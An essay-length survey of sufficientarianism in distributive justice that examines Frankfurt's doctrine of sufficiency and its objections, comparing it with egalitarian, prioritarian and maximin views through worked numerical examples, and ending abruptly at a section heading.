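# Objections to sufficiency as the whole of distributive justice

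## What a rule for distributing benefits has to settle

Sufficientarianism is a family of views in moral and political philosophy on which, when some people have more than others, what matters most is that everyone has enough. Harry Frankfurt gave the idea its most uncompromising form in 1987 with his doctrine of sufficiency, which holds that once everyone has enough, it makes no moral difference who has more. Later writers split the doctrine into a positive thesis (it is especially important that people have enough) and a negative thesis (above that level no further principle of distribution applies). Much of the argument since then has been about whether the negative thesis is defensible.

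The argument is part of the subject of distributive justice, which concerns how benefits and burdens should be distributed among the members of a society. Nearly every change to taxes, schools or hospitals affects that distribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* argues that keeping the present distribution is also a choice, so governments cannot avoid choosing by citing disagreement as a reason to wait.

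Philosophers usually simplify the subject before they argue about it. In *Equality or Priority?*, a lecture he gave in 1991, Parfit (1995) compared outcomes that contain exactly the same people, supposed that we know how well off each of them would be, and asked which outcome is better. He assumed that nobody has a prior claim to the goods and that nobody deserves more than anybody else. This set aside Robert Nozick's objection that most goods already belong to somebody and are not up for distribution, as well as the view that people should get what they deserve. Under these assumptions, a distributive principle is a ranking, from better to worse, of the ways in which a group of people might share some good. Anyone proposing such a ranking has to specify a currency, meaning the good whose distribution counts, and a pattern, meaning the feature of the distribution that makes it better or worse.

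### The currency

The word "currency" comes from Cohen's *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989), which took up a question that the economist Amartya Sen had put to egalitarians ten years earlier: equality of what? A sufficientarian likewise has to say what people should have enough of.

The benefit could be welfare, which Cohen understood as either enjoyment or the satisfaction of a person's preferences. It could also be resources, whether money or what John Rawls called primary goods, all-purpose means such as income and opportunities. Sen proposed capability, roughly what a person is actually able to do and to be. The choice can change whether a distribution counts as equal. Cohen described people with kidney failure who need twice the ordinary ration of resources because half of it goes on dialysis. If they have the same money as everyone else, they are equal in resources but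 far behind in welfare. Rawls gave an example that counts against equalizing welfare, in which one man is satisfied with milk, bread and beans, while another is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. Equal welfare would require giving the second man more money, which strikes many people as absurd. Frankfurt wrote about money, but most of his successors have preferred welfare or capabilities, and an objection to enough money as the standard may not apply to enough welfare.

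Philosophers' examples often use numbers to represent how well off people are. Parfit stipulated that each extra unit is a roughly equal benefit to whoever receives it, so someone who rises from 99 to 100 gains as much as someone who rises from 9 to 10. These units cannot be pounds or dollars, since the same sum usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. We need the stipulation to hold the size of a benefit fixed while we ask whether it matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Parfit added that real differences in how well off people are do not come in exact figures. The examples use exact figures only to show the structure of a choice.

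### Four patterns

Suppose there are two possible outcomes for two people, A and B. In the first, (200, 99), A has 200 units and B has 99. In the second, (100, 100), both have 100. *Enough Is Too Much* (Knight 2021) bases an argument on this pair of outcomes that clearly distinguishes the main rivals to sufficiency.

| Pattern | What counts | (200, 99) | (100, 100) | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
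| Maximising the total | Sum of units | 299 | 200 | (200, 99) |
| Equality | Gap between A and B | 101 | 0 | (100, 100) |
| Prioritarianism, with square roots | Sum of square roots | 24.09 | 20.00 | (200, 99) |
| Maximin | Level of the worst off | 99 | 100 | (100, 100) |

Someone who maximises the total adds up the units and ignores who has them. When the units measure welfare, this is the utilitarian ranking. An egalitarian, in the sense used here, thinks it bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. Almost all egalitarians think other things are bad too, so they weigh the gap against the total and might well accept (200, 99).

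Maximin ranks distributions by the level of the worst-off person alone. A refinement called leximin breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on. A rule for choosing under uncertainty is also called maximin, but Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, warned economists that it is very different from the distributive one.

Prioritarianism takes longer to explain. Parfit put the idea in one line: benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. The standard way to make it precise, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) adopts, is to pass each person's level *w* through a function *g* before adding up:

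value of an outcome = *g*(*w*₁) + *g*(*w*₂) + … + *g*(*w*ₙ)

The function must be strictly increasing, so that a benefit always counts for something, and strictly concave, so that each further unit counts for less than the one before. The square root is one such function. Going from 99 to 100 adds about 0.050 to the score, while going from 199 to 200 adds about 0.035. In the example, A's second hundred units add 4.14 and B's hundredth unit adds only 0.05, so the prioritarian agrees with the utilitarian. For a prioritarian to prefer (100, 100), B's hundredth unit would have to count for more than A's second hundred units combined.

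Prioritarianism leaves open how steeply the weight on benefits should fall as people become better off, and the choice can change which option ranks higher. Parfit's example came from Thomas Nagel, who imagined a parent choosing between a city where a disabled child can get treatment and a suburb where a healthy child would flourish. Parfit gave the healthy child 20 and the disabled child 10 in the city, and 25 and 9 in the suburb. Most people drawn to prioritarianism want to choose the city. Adding the square roots of these numbers favors the suburb, 8.00 to 7.63. Using −1/*w* instead, which makes the weight fall more steeply, narrowly favors the city, −0.150 to −0.151. Prioritarianism is therefore a family of rankings, and a prioritarian has to choose a function in order to say what to do.

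Priority and equality are easy to confuse because both favour the worse off. Parfit distinguished them by comparing the worse off to people at high altitude, who find it harder to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Likewise, on the prioritarian view, a benefit to someone at 10 matters as much as it does because 10 is low, whether or not anyone else is at 20.

### Transfers and levelling down

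Economists and philosophers test these patterns against the Pigou–Dalton principle, which concerns transfers from a better-off person to a worse-off one. *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice* (Adler 2013) describes these transfers as "non-leaky", meaning the recipient gains exactly what the giver loses, and "non-rank-switching", meaning the recipient does not end up ahead of the giver. The principle counts any such transfer as an improvement if nobody else's holdings change.

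Moving 40 units from A to B, for instance, changes (200, 99) to (160, 139). The total is still 299, so a utilitarian is indifferent, and utilitarianism therefore violates the principle. The gap shrinks from 101 to 21, so an egalitarian prefers the result. The sum of square roots rises from 24.09 to 24.44, and the sum would also rise with any other strictly concave function. Maximin satisfies the principle in this two-person case but not in general. If there is also a third person at 50 whom the transfer doesn't affect, the level of the worst off stays the same, so maximin is indifferent. Leximin avoids this problem by comparing the next worst off when the worst off are tied.

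The step from (200, 99) to (100, 100) is not a Pigou–Dalton transfer, because A loses 100 units and B gains only one, so the total falls by 99. The principle therefore does not rank the two outcomes, and a person can accept it and still choose (200, 99).

Now suppose the leak is total, so that a misfortune lowers A from 200 to 99, eliminating the inequality, but does nothing for B. Anyone who thinks inequality bad in itself must concede that this change is in one way for the better, although it is worse for A and better for no one. Parfit called this the levelling-down objection. In his own example, on the widest egalitarian view, it would be in one way better to blind the sighted, even if this did nothing for the blind.

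Egalitarians can reply that they care about other things too, and so can condemn the blinding all things considered. Parfit (2012) thought this missed the point, because the objection is to the claim that levelling down is good in any way, however heavily other values outweigh it. Larry Temkin argued that the objection depends on the assumption that one outcome cannot be better than another in any respect unless it is better for somebody. This assumption is hard to square with the case of a woman who can conceive now and have a child whose life will be barely worth living, or wait two months and have a different child who will be happy. Conceiving now seems the worse choice, yet it is worse for nobody. Prioritarians have answered that they can drop the assumption and keep the complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports their example of four people who could be at (3, 7, 10,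 15) or at (1, 1, 5, 5). They doubt that our concern for fair shares gives us any reason to welcome the second outcome.

Temkin's argument is good enough to keep the levelling-down objection from refuting egalitarianism. The objection still explains why many people who want to favour the worse off have looked for a way to do so without valuing equality. Priority is one such way, and sufficiency is another, since making a rich person less rich gives nobody enough.

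### Thresholds, and how much they weigh

None of the four patterns in the table contains a special level. Sufficientarians add one, the threshold at which a person counts as having enough. But almost everyone uses thresholds of some kind, so defining when a threshold makes a view sufficientarian takes some care.

Knight imagines a drug of which people need 100 pills to be free of severe pain, with any further pills being merely decorative. Every theory then has a reason to care about the hundredth pill. Utilitarians care because it ends a good deal of suffering, egalitarians because people who are short of pills are worse off than the rest, and prioritarians because they give extra weight to benefits for those people. The threshold is instrumental, since it matters only because of what the pills do for welfare. Policies that guarantee a minimum of schooling or health care may also have only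 an instrumental justification. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, for example, recommends securing certain capabilities for everyone as a means to a society of equals.

A distinctively sufficientarian threshold matters in itself. Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, defines sufficientarians as holding that we have non-instrumental reasons to give benefits below some level priority over benefits of the same good above it. Suppose we measure benefits in whatever ultimately matters, rather than in resources such as medicine or money. The threshold is non-instrumental if reaching it still has a significance that the size of the benefit and the recipient's low position do not explain. Otherwise, utilitarianism or prioritarianism can fully explain why the benefit matters.

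Knight sets the threshold at 100 units of whatever good the theory is about, and every numerical example below does the same. So in (200, 99) one person has enough, and in (100, 100) both do. The figure is arbitrary. Knight argues that 99 and 100 are close as amounts of benefit, and that people who believe in the threshold think the two levels differ greatly in another way, so placing them side by side is not unfair to sufficientarians. The convention comes with two further assumptions. People can be better off above 100 than at it, since otherwise there would be no benefits above the threshold to rank lower. And what 100 units consists of may vary from place to place. If it is harder to be content among people who are much richer, for example, having enough will take more money there.

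The rule must also settle how much weight the threshold has against everything else. Its priority can be lexical, meaning absolute, or weighted. The term "lexical" is Rawls's, and Whitfield, in *The Priority of Liberty*, compares the ordering to alphabetical order. The second letter of a word affects its place in a dictionary only when the first letters match, and when one goal has lexical priority over another, the second goal can likewise only break ties. Rawls gave basic liberties lexical priority over economic advantages, so that no increase in wealth could justify a sacrifice of liberty.

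A lexical threshold ranks outcomes by two scores. The main score counts every level above 100 as 100, applies a concave function to each level, and adds up the results. With square roots, (200, 99) scores 19.95 and (100, 100) scores 20, so the second outcome ranks higher. The scores would be the same if A had two million instead of 200. The second score, which covers what people have above the threshold, is used only when two outcomes tie on the main score.

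Under weighted priority, a unit below the threshold counts for more than a unit above it, by some fixed weight. If the threshold is 100 and the weight is 50, B's missing unit in (200, 99) counts for 50 and A's extra units count for 100, so (200, 99) is better than (100, 100). If the weight is 150, (100, 100) is better until A's level in the first outcome passes 250. However high the weight, a large enough gain above the threshold outweighs a given loss below it, whereas under lexical priority no gain above the threshold can.

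Those who treat sufficiency as the whole of distributive concern hold that the only thing that matters in itself about how a good is distributed is whether people have enough. Others treat sufficiency as one part. They agree that having enough matters in itself but think equality or priority matters too, either weighed against sufficiency or considered only once people have enough.

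## Frankfurt's doctrine of sufficiency

Harry Frankfurt thought that all that matters about the distribution of money is whether everyone has enough. His article *Equality as a Moral Ideal*, published in *Ethics* in 1987, argues that economic equality has no value of its own and proposes the doctrine of sufficiency as a replacement. According to *On Harry Frankfurt's "Equality as a Moral Ideal"* (Mulligan 2015), the article became a standard objection to egalitarianism. But several of Frankfurt's arguments could succeed against equality without supporting sufficiency.

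### The thesis and its limits

Frankfurt rejects what he calls economic egalitarianism, the view that it is desirable for everyone to have the same income and wealth ("money", for short). He holds that what matters morally about money is that everyone has enough. If everyone did, he wrote in 1987, it would be of "no moral consequence" whether some had more than others.

Frankfurt denies that equal holdings of money are good apart from their effects. He doesn't oppose policies that reduce inequality. He allows that economic equality may be very valuable as a means, and that pursuing it might even be the most feasible way of getting everyone enough. His thesis is only about money, not equal votes or equal legal rights. In a 1997 essay, he argued that equality of welfare, opportunity or respect isn't valuable in itself either, but that is a further claim with its own arguments.

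Deveaux (2017) thinks that research on the harms of inequality is a reason to reconsider Frankfurt's view, and cites an OECD report that rising inequality threatens growth and reduces social mobility. Frankfurt could accept this evidence, because it shows only that inequality has harmful effects. But the evidence does reduce the practical importance of his thesis. If inequality tends to keep people poor, a government that cares only about whether people have enough will still have to spend much of its time on inequality.

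Frankfurt revised the article for his book *On Inequality*, where it became the first part, *Economic Equality as a Moral Ideal* (2015). In the key sentence, he now describes differences among people who have enough as of "no special or deliberate concern". This sounds weaker, since something can matter a little without deserving special concern, but Frankfurt probably didn't mean to weaken his claim. He still asserts in the second part that equality as such has no moral importance, and Rondel (2016), in *Egalitarians, sufficientarians, and mathematicians*, found no noteworthy difference in substance between the book and the earlier essays.

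The book's new opening is more of a departure. It responds to President Obama, who had called income inequality the defining challenge of the time. Frankfurt answers that poverty is the more fundamental problem, since we could eliminate inequality by making everyone equally poor. But he adds that the very rich have too much, accuses them of "economic gluttony", and wants to reduce excessive affluence as well as poverty. This is consistent with rejecting egalitarianism, because we can call someone a glutton by looking at what he needs, without comparing him to anybody. It is harder to reconcile with the claim that what matters is having enough. Frankfurt objects to gluttony partly because it is disgusting to see beside deprivation, an objection that no longer applies once everyone has enough. But he also objects that it is bad for the gluttons, and that objection would still apply.

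### What counts as enough

Frankfurt uses "enough" to mean that a standard has been met, not that a limit has been reached and any more would be bad, as in "I've had enough!" A person has enough money if he is content, or if it is reasonable for him to be content, with having no more than he has. This means he does not, or cannot reasonably, blame whatever is wrong with his life on having too little money. He can meet this condition because nothing much is wrong with his life, or because he is miserable for reasons that money would not fix, such as a lack of love or meaning.

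Frankfurt's standard is well above subsistence. He remarks that people are not generally content with living on the brink, and says that someone with just barely enough to get by does not have enough in his sense. A person can meet the standard and still want more. Further money might bring a contented person pleasure, and he might even give up some leisure to get it, but he has no active interest in getting more.

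Frankfurt thinks it is not irrational to be content with less satisfaction than one could have, because being satisfied with how things are is an excellent reason for having little interest in changing them. He compares the contented person to a man who deeply loves an altogether worthy woman. We don't ordinarily criticise such a man on the ground that he might have done even better.

Rondel objects that the lack of an active interest in more is too subjective a test and can err in both directions. By this test, a very rich entrepreneur who is obsessed with getting richer would not have enough. Robert Goodin's example of a sharecropper would seem to have enough, even though he is deep in debt to his landlord and is satisfied only because he has not heard that employers up North pay higher wages.

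Frankfurt can answer both cases by appealing to the word "reasonable". It would be reasonable for the entrepreneur to be content, so she has enough, while the sharecropper is content only out of ignorance. Frankfurt warns that discouragement can lead people to settle for too little. But by his definition, a person has enough if they are content *or* reasonably content, so this reply requires dropping the first condition, which the sharecropper meets. The account then depends on what makes contentment reasonable. Frankfurt says that contentment may rest on an intelligent appraisal of one's own life, which gives other people little basis for judging whether it is reasonable, and later sufficientarians have looked for more objective thresholds.

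### Comparing ourselves with others

Frankfurt thinks that belief in economic equality harms people. How much money a person needs depends on the life he wants to lead, and usually not directly on what other people have. Someone who thinks equality matters for its own sake will compare his income with theirs anyway, which distracts him from finding out what he himself cares about. Frankfurt calls this effect alienating. He believes egalitarianism has also led intellectuals to neglect the question of what it is to have enough, because an equal share is much easier to calculate than a sufficient one.

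Frankfurt concedes that other people's circumstances can show us what is possible or normal, and that if people compete for power or prestige, how much is enough for one depends on how much the others have.

Mulligan, who is sympathetic, illustrates the point with Sophie, whose life plan includes getting a certain amount of some good. She gets it and is content until she discovers that Bill has more. But Bill may have wanted even more, and may have given up a great deal to get what he has. Sophie cannot judge whether her own life is going well from the fact that he has more of this one good.

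This is good advice for Sophie, but as an argument against equality it has a gap, since a belief can be bad for the people who hold it and still be true. Rondel also points out that Frankfurt's claim is about personal ethics, while egalitarians are mostly concerned with institutions, which, in a remark of Thomas Nagel's that Rondel quotes, "don't have their own lives to lead". A tax authority, for example, has no authentic needs of its own to neglect when it compares people's incomes.

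In his review of Frankfurt's *On Inequality*, also titled *On Inequality*, Weithman suggests a premise that would fill both gaps, although Frankfurt never states it. The premise is roughly that we can work out what people are entitled to by asking what they should care about receiving. If people should care about getting enough for a satisfying life, and should not care about getting as much as others, then they are entitled to enough and not to equality.

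Weithman thinks the premise is false. Even if people should care only about having enough, respect for citizens as equals could still entitle each of them to an equal share. People would then be entitled to something they had no need to think about, which is not very strange if a just society's institutions reliably provide it. A follower of Rawls could say the same about the shares people earn in an economy arranged to make the worst off as well off as possible. This Rawlsian would agree with Frankfurt that equal holdings are not fundamental but still reject the doctrine of sufficiency.

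Weithman also works out how Frankfurt might answer. For Frankfurt, treating people with respect means responding to their particular capacities, needs and potential rather than to an abstract status they share with everyone else. If this kind of respect should govern distribution, we respect people by giving them what they need for lives they can identify with. Weithman replies that this is closer to the care parents have for their children than to respect. Parents can act on it because they know their children well, but a government would have to collect far more information about its citizens than it could or should. Frankfurt could say that entitlements depend on what people would *reasonably* want, but then somebody has to determine what that is.

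Weithman's last objection seems the most serious. Two people may end up equally satisfied even though one, having less money, had far fewer ways of life to choose from. A sufficientarian sees nothing wrong with this if both are above the threshold, but it may be incompatible with treating them as equals. Although Frankfurt gives us a reason to care about people's particular needs, he doesn't give any reason to think that respecting them as equals is irrelevant to what they should get.

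### Diminishing marginal utility

Some people support equality because they think it maximises total utility. Frankfurt takes his version of this argument from the economist Abba Lerner. It assumes that each further dollar brings a person less utility than the one before, and that everyone gets the same utility from the same amount of money. A dollar therefore gives a poorer person more utility than a richer one, so total utility is highest when everyone has the same amount of money.

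Frankfurt rejects both assumptions. People's utility functions differ, because illness or disability limits what some can enjoy and because some people enjoy things more heartily than others. The marginal utility of money need not diminish, because people who tire of one good can buy a different one. People also enjoy some goods more after repeated exposure, as when they acquire a taste for something.

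The most important exceptions are what Frankfurt calls utility thresholds. The dollar that completes a long program of saving may bring more utility than all the earlier dollars combined, and the same is true of the last item in a collection. Lerner had argued that rational consumers buy the most satisfying things first, so later purchases must satisfy them less. Frankfurt responds with an example in which popcorn and butter cost a dollar each. Plain popcorn gives someone 3 units of satisfaction, butter alone gives her 1, and the two together give her 20. Her first dollar, spent on popcorn, brings her 3 units, and her second, spent on butter, brings her 17. If two such people have a dollar each, their total satisfaction is 6, but it is 20 if one of them has both dollars. Lerner also overlooked the possibility that a consumer didn't buy something earlier because she couldn't afford it.

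In *Economic Equality as a Moral Ideal*, Frankfurt also argues that if the poor receive money from the rich, they will bid up the prices of goods they previously couldn't afford, and people in the middle will have to consume less. He concludes that redistribution cannot reliably raise total utility. But he gives no figures, and if the loss to people in the middle only partly offset the gain to the poor, the total would still rise.

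Frankfurt shows that equality does not always maximise utility. It might still do so quite often, since money may usually do more for the poor even if there are a few exceptions. More importantly, Lerner's argument treats equality as a means to greater satisfaction, so people who value equality for its own sake don't need that argument. Utility thresholds don't support the doctrine of sufficiency either. They are points at which money does an unusual amount of good, so a utilitarian has every reason to care about them, as with the hundredth pill in Knight's example.

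### Ten people and forty units

In Frankfurt's best-known example, ten people each need at least five units of some medicine or food to stay alive, and there are only forty units. Everyone dies if the units are shared equally, but eight people survive if they get five each. Frankfurt says it would be "morally grotesque" to insist on equality in this case. He also thinks it unreasonable to demand that inequalities benefit the worst off, since saving the eight does nothing for the two who die. He thinks a better response to scarcity is to make sure that as many people as possible have enough.

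He then supposes that there are forty-one units. After eight people have received enough, one unit is left over. Frankfurt denies that it should go to one of the two people who have nothing, because that person needs five units and will die even with the extra one. The unit might even make him worse off, if it only prolongs his starvation. In the 2015 version, Frankfurt says that we might as well keep the unit in reserve, throw it away, or give it to one of the survivors as a gesture. He concludes more generally that people below a threshold do not necessarily benefit from moving closer to it.

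Rondel grants that they do not *necessarily* benefit, but says that they virtually always do. It is much better to have almost enough food than to be chronically malnourished. Frankfurt would not altogether disagree, since he says that moving closer can be good in itself or can make it likelier that a person will cross the threshold later. But the example is built so that neither is true, and it therefore gives no guidance for ordinary shortages, where we may have to choose between lifting one person just over the threshold and helping another who is far below it. (Simply counting the people who have enough would favour the person near the threshold, even if the other, who would remain below it, stood to gain much more.)

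The example counts mainly against strict egalitarianism. Suppose that each survivor has a life worth 100 units of welfare, and count death as zero. Dividing the medicine equally produces a total of 0 and saving eight people produces 800, so a utilitarian saves the eight. A prioritarian who adds up the square roots of welfare does the same, since the totals are 0 and 80. Leximin also ranks saving the eight higher. Maximin ranks the two outcomes equally, because the worst-off person dies either way. Most egalitarians also care about how well people's lives go, and they would save the eight too.

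The forty-first unit doesn't separate these views either. Prioritarians give extra weight to *benefits* for the worse off, and the unit wouldn't benefit someone who will die anyway. If it would give one of the survivors even a little pleasure, prioritarians would give it to that survivor.

So the example refutes only the view that we should equalise resources no matter what happens. Rondel says that almost nobody has held this view about money, apart from a few eccentrics like the French revolutionary Babeuf. In Frankfurt's defence, he announced economic equality as his target, and in 1987 Parfit had not yet given the lecture that made prioritarianism a familiar alternative. But the 2015 book does not discuss prioritarianism either, which Rondel regrets. The omission matters for the doctrine of sufficiency because prioritarians also think comparisons are unimportant in themselves, but still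 favour the worse off when everyone has enough. Nothing in Frankfurt's case against comparisons shows that they are wrong.

Chung (2016), in *Is Harry Frankfurt's "Doctrine of Sufficiency" Sufficient?*, argues that the example counts against the doctrine. Five units are barely enough to survive, and Frankfurt says that someone with barely enough does not have enough. By his definition, giving eight people five units each gives nobody enough. Chung supposes that the ten people would need 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 units to be reasonably content. The first six amounts add up to 40. To maximise the number of people who have enough, we should therefore make six people content and let four die, when we could have saved eight.

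Frankfurt has a fairly good answer. In his 1987 article, he says that giving enough to as many people as possible is "especially compelling" when having enough coincides with avoiding catastrophe, which suggests he knew that the two do not always coincide. He could say that enough medicine is the amount that keeps a person alive, and that contentment is the standard for money. This makes his position consistent, but it also means that an example about medicine lends little support to a doctrine about money, since what we find compelling in the example is that eight people live.

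Chung considers two ways of repairing the doctrine. One comes from the philosopher Robert Huseby, who sets a lower threshold at survival and a higher one at contentment, and gives strong priority to people below the lower one. This saves eight people. Chung objects that it wastes resources. If one person has seven units and is content, another has none and needs five to live, and we have one more unit to give, Huseby's view implies that it should go to the second person, who will die anyway. But this objection seems to confuse resources with benefits. If the priority is for benefiting people below the lower threshold, it does not require giving the second person a unit that won't help.

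The other repair adds a proviso, based on T. M. Scanlon's work, that we may not maximise the number of people with enough when doing so violates a principle that no one could reasonably reject. A principle against letting more people die than necessary would then protect the eight. Chung points out that economic egalitarians can add the same proviso, and would then save the eight as well. This seems right, and once both sides have the proviso, the example no longer favours either.

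### Having too little and having less

Frankfurt thinks that when people see extreme wealth beside extreme poverty, what bothers them is that the poor have too little, not that they have less than others. Many people mistakenly conclude that inequality is wrong in itself. As evidence, he points out that inequality between the well-to-do and the extremely rich doesn't bother us. He adds that many egalitarians don't care whether they have as much as other people, and would be appalled if their children cared about this.

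In the 1987 article, Frankfurt reads other philosophers in the same way. Ronald Dworkin had described an ideal under which no citizen has less than an equal share of resources merely so that others can have more. To show that the United States fell short of it, Dworkin cited people who were chronically unemployed or earned wages below any realistic poverty line. Frankfurt replied that this is evidence of poverty, and that Dworkin was really concerned that these people could not earn a decent living.

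Frankfurt treats Nagel's example of the parent choosing between the city and the suburbs similarly. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the disabled child, even though the healthy child would gain more from the suburbs, and he regarded this as an egalitarian judgment. Frankfurt agrees about the urgency, but says it arises because the disabled child's condition is so bad, not because it is worse than the sibling's.

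These readings are plausible, but the examples all involve people who are badly off. The poor have too little and also have less than others, so we can't tell from our judgments about them which of the two facts we are responding to. Frankfurt shows that egalitarians need better examples. To show that inequality *never* matters in itself, he has to rely on cases in which everyone has plenty, and his main case is the gap between the well-to-do and the very rich.

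That case is weaker than it looks, because a prioritarian would also expect us to feel very little about the gap between the well-off and the very rich. With square roots, one more unit adds about 0.15 to the score if it goes to someone at 10, 0.005 if it goes to someone at 10,000, and 0.0005 if it goes to someone at a million. The difference between the last two is real but easy to overlook. Critics have described unfair distributions among people who all have enough, which many readers find troubling. Frankfurt can reply that some other wrong, such as an abuse of power, explains the reaction in many of these cases. Egalitarians who don't envy their richer neighbours can still object to inequality, just as someone can be relaxed about her own salary but think the pay system is unjust to other people.

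Chung argues that Frankfurt's doctrine doesn't even give the answer Frankfurt wants about Nagel's family. Suppose that the threshold is 100, that the healthy child would be at 150 in the suburbs and 90 in the city, and that the disabled child would be at 40 in the suburbs and 50 in the city. (The figures are illustrative, but they fit Nagel's description, in which the healthy child finds city life positively disagreeable and the disabled child is still miserable there, though less so.) The healthy child has enough in the suburbs, and neither child has enough in the city. If the aim is to maximise the number of people who have enough, the family should move to the suburbs.

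If the healthy child would still have enough in the city, say 110, then one child has enough in either place. Chung thinks Frankfurt's remarks about the forty-first unit would still permit choosing the suburbs, since moving to the city brings the disabled child closer to the threshold but not over it. The comparison is unconvincing. Frankfurt withholds the extra unit because it does the dying person no good, whereas treatment makes the child less miserable. He also says it is generally reasonable to give higher priority to people in need.

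The original version of the case is more difficult for Frankfurt. Chung suggests that he would have to direct any remaining benefits to the worse off, even when they don't lift anyone over a threshold, and that the doctrine would then have "virtually collapsed into prioritarianism". Even this would not solve the problem. As long as the number of people with enough comes first, the doctrine still favors the suburbs, because one child would have enough there and none would otherwise. Frankfurt would have to stop counting how many people have enough and consider how far below the threshold each child is.

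He could do that without becoming a prioritarian. The shortfalls are 10 and 50 in the city, and 0 and 60 in the suburbs. Each pair adds up to 60, so if deeper shortfalls matter more than shallow ones, the city is better. Unlike a prioritarian, someone who reasons this way gives no weight to the 50 units the healthy child would have above the threshold in the suburbs. Frankfurt's explanation of Nagel's case, that the disabled child's need is urgent, fits this view well. But a prioritarian whose weights fall steeply enough would also choose the city. Using −1/*w*, for example, the city scores −0.0311 and the suburbs −0.0317. The case therefore gives no reason to think that benefits stop mattering at 100.

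## The positive, negative and shift theses

Frankfurt could call the disabled child's need urgent without claiming that the healthy child's gains above 100 count for nothing. His doctrine makes both claims, and philosophers now usually assess them separately. Casal, in *Why sufficiency is not enough* (2007), called them the positive thesis and the negative thesis. Benbaji had already written of "the negative and the positive claims" in *The Doctrine of Sufficiency* (2005), but Casal's definitions became standard. In *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (2012), Shields proposed replacing the negative thesis with a weaker claim, the shift thesis, which he developed in his book *Just Enough* (2016).

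### The positive thesis

The positive thesis is that it is especially important for people to live above a certain threshold, free from deprivation. Few critics of sufficiency deny this. Farrelly reported in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (2007) that Casal, herself a critic, concluded that principles of sufficiency can supplement equality and priority but cannot replace them. In *Sufficiency as Freedom from Duress* (2015), Axelsen and Nielsen, who also defend the negative thesis, call the positive thesis "rather uncontroversial". They give the example of helping a blind person regain a normal level of eyesight, which almost everyone thinks especially important.

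People can agree on the positive thesis partly because it leaves open why the threshold matters. Restoring someone's sight, like supplying the hundredth pill in Knight's example, is important on almost any view. In *Reply to Critics*, Shields (2017) means a stricter version, that we have weighty *non-instrumental* reasons to secure at least enough of some good. Utilitarians must reject this version, and so must prioritarians whose weights decline smoothly. Most critics therefore accept the positive thesis as a claim about which needs are urgent, and a smaller group of pluralists accept it as a claim about what matters in itself.

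Neither version makes sufficiency the whole of distributive justice. An egalitarian can hold that everyone must have enough, and that we should then share whatever is left equally. Vandamme points out in *Why not More Equality?* that the positive thesis alone fits easily into this kind of hybrid theory. Many people think the negative thesis makes sufficientarianism complete, because it rules out any other distributive requirement. According to Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci's *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026), virtually all proponents of sufficiency accept the positive thesis, and a large share also accept the negative thesis.

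The negative thesis isn't enough by itself either. Someone who thinks that governments should never redistribute will agree that no distributive principle applies once everyone has enough, because they think none ever applies. Frankfurt's doctrine needs both theses, and each needs its own argument.

### Two readings of the negative thesis

Casal defined the negative thesis as denying the relevance of "certain additional distributive requirements". *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism* quotes her fuller description, in which sufficientarians reject egalitarian and prioritarian reasoning, at least above some critical threshold. Shields states the thesis more broadly, saying that once people have enough, no distributive reasons apply to benefits and burdens.

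The difference matters when everyone has enough but some outcomes contain far more benefit than others. Shields devised an example with six people, which Nielsen (2017), in *Shielding Sufficientarianism from the Shift*, adapted so that nobody falls below the threshold. With all the figures multiplied by 20, to put the threshold at 100, the three outcomes are these:

| Outcome | Levels of the six people | Total |
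|---|---|---|
| A | Five at 20,000, one at 100 | 100,100 |
| B | All six at 100 | 600 |
| C | One at 5,600, five at 100 | 6,100 |

On what we can call the equal-value reading, all three outcomes are equally good, because everyone has enough in each. On the total-benefit reading, A is best, then C, then B, because we can still prefer more benefit to less. But we must not rank the outcomes by how equally people share the benefits, or give extra weight to whoever has least.

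The equal-value reading is hard to accept. Five people are much better off in A than in B, and nobody is worse off. If B is just as good, it doesn't matter whether those five people get this enormous benefit.

Nielsen defends the equal-value reading by questioning the numbers in the example. He imagines a person at the threshold as having a stable income, decent housing, good health and an autonomous life, and he thinks it is meaningless to suppose that someone else has 200 times as much welfare. Someone could have 200 times as much money, but critics of sufficiency rarely think that money is what ultimately matters. Shields replies that the negative thesis is supposed to hold even if huge differences in welfare *are* possible, so denying that they are possible doesn't defend it. This seems right, and the example also works with smaller numbers. If five people could be at 150 rather than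 100, with the sixth no worse off, it would still be odd to regard the improvement as worthless.

A more promising defence is that the thesis is only about justice. Axelsen and Nielsen say that inequalities above the threshold are irrelevant to justice, which allows other reasons, such as benevolence, for choosing A over B. A defender must then add those reasons before answering Parfit's question of which outcome is better. If the added reason is that more benefit is better, the complete view ranks the three outcomes just as the total-benefit reading does.

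Roger Crisp's version of sufficiency also suggests the total-benefit reading. In a passage quoted in Shields's 2012 article, Crisp gives priority to the worse off only when they are "themselves badly off". Someone can deny that a well-off person's benefits have *priority* without denying that they have value. The natural way to value them is to add up the units, since the sum is the same whoever holds them. If we take 1,000 units in outcome A from someone at 20,000 and give them to the person at 100, the total doesn't change, so on this reading the transfer is no improvement. Inequality among people who have enough therefore doesn't matter on either reading, though the two readings differ on waste.

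Basili and colleagues describe a formal rule that gives the same verdict as the equal-value reading. The rule grades each person 1 for having enough and 0 for not having enough. Assuming a finite number of possible levels, they prove that any such rule must use thresholds if having more never lowers a person's grade, nobody else's holdings affect it, and the same standard applies to everyone. A distribution passes if every person gets a 1, so A, B and C all pass, and the grades provide no basis for distinguishing them. Basili and colleagues regard this pass-or-fail judgment as the common core of sufficiency views. They add that when a distribution fails, egalitarian or utilitarian criteria may guide the remedy, so on this modest interpretation a sufficiency standard need only identify when something is wrong.

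The negative thesis is ambiguous in one more way. Timmer notes that philosophers use it both as a range principle, on which no distributive criteria apply above the threshold, and as a priority rule, on which benefits below the threshold have lexical priority over benefits above it. The range principle settles how A, B and C compare, because everyone has enough in all three. It does not settle the choice between (200, 99) and (100, 100), because one person lacks enough in the first outcome. A sufficientarian could accept the range principle and still think that the first person's hundred extra units outweigh the one unit the second person lacks.

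### A bend in the curve

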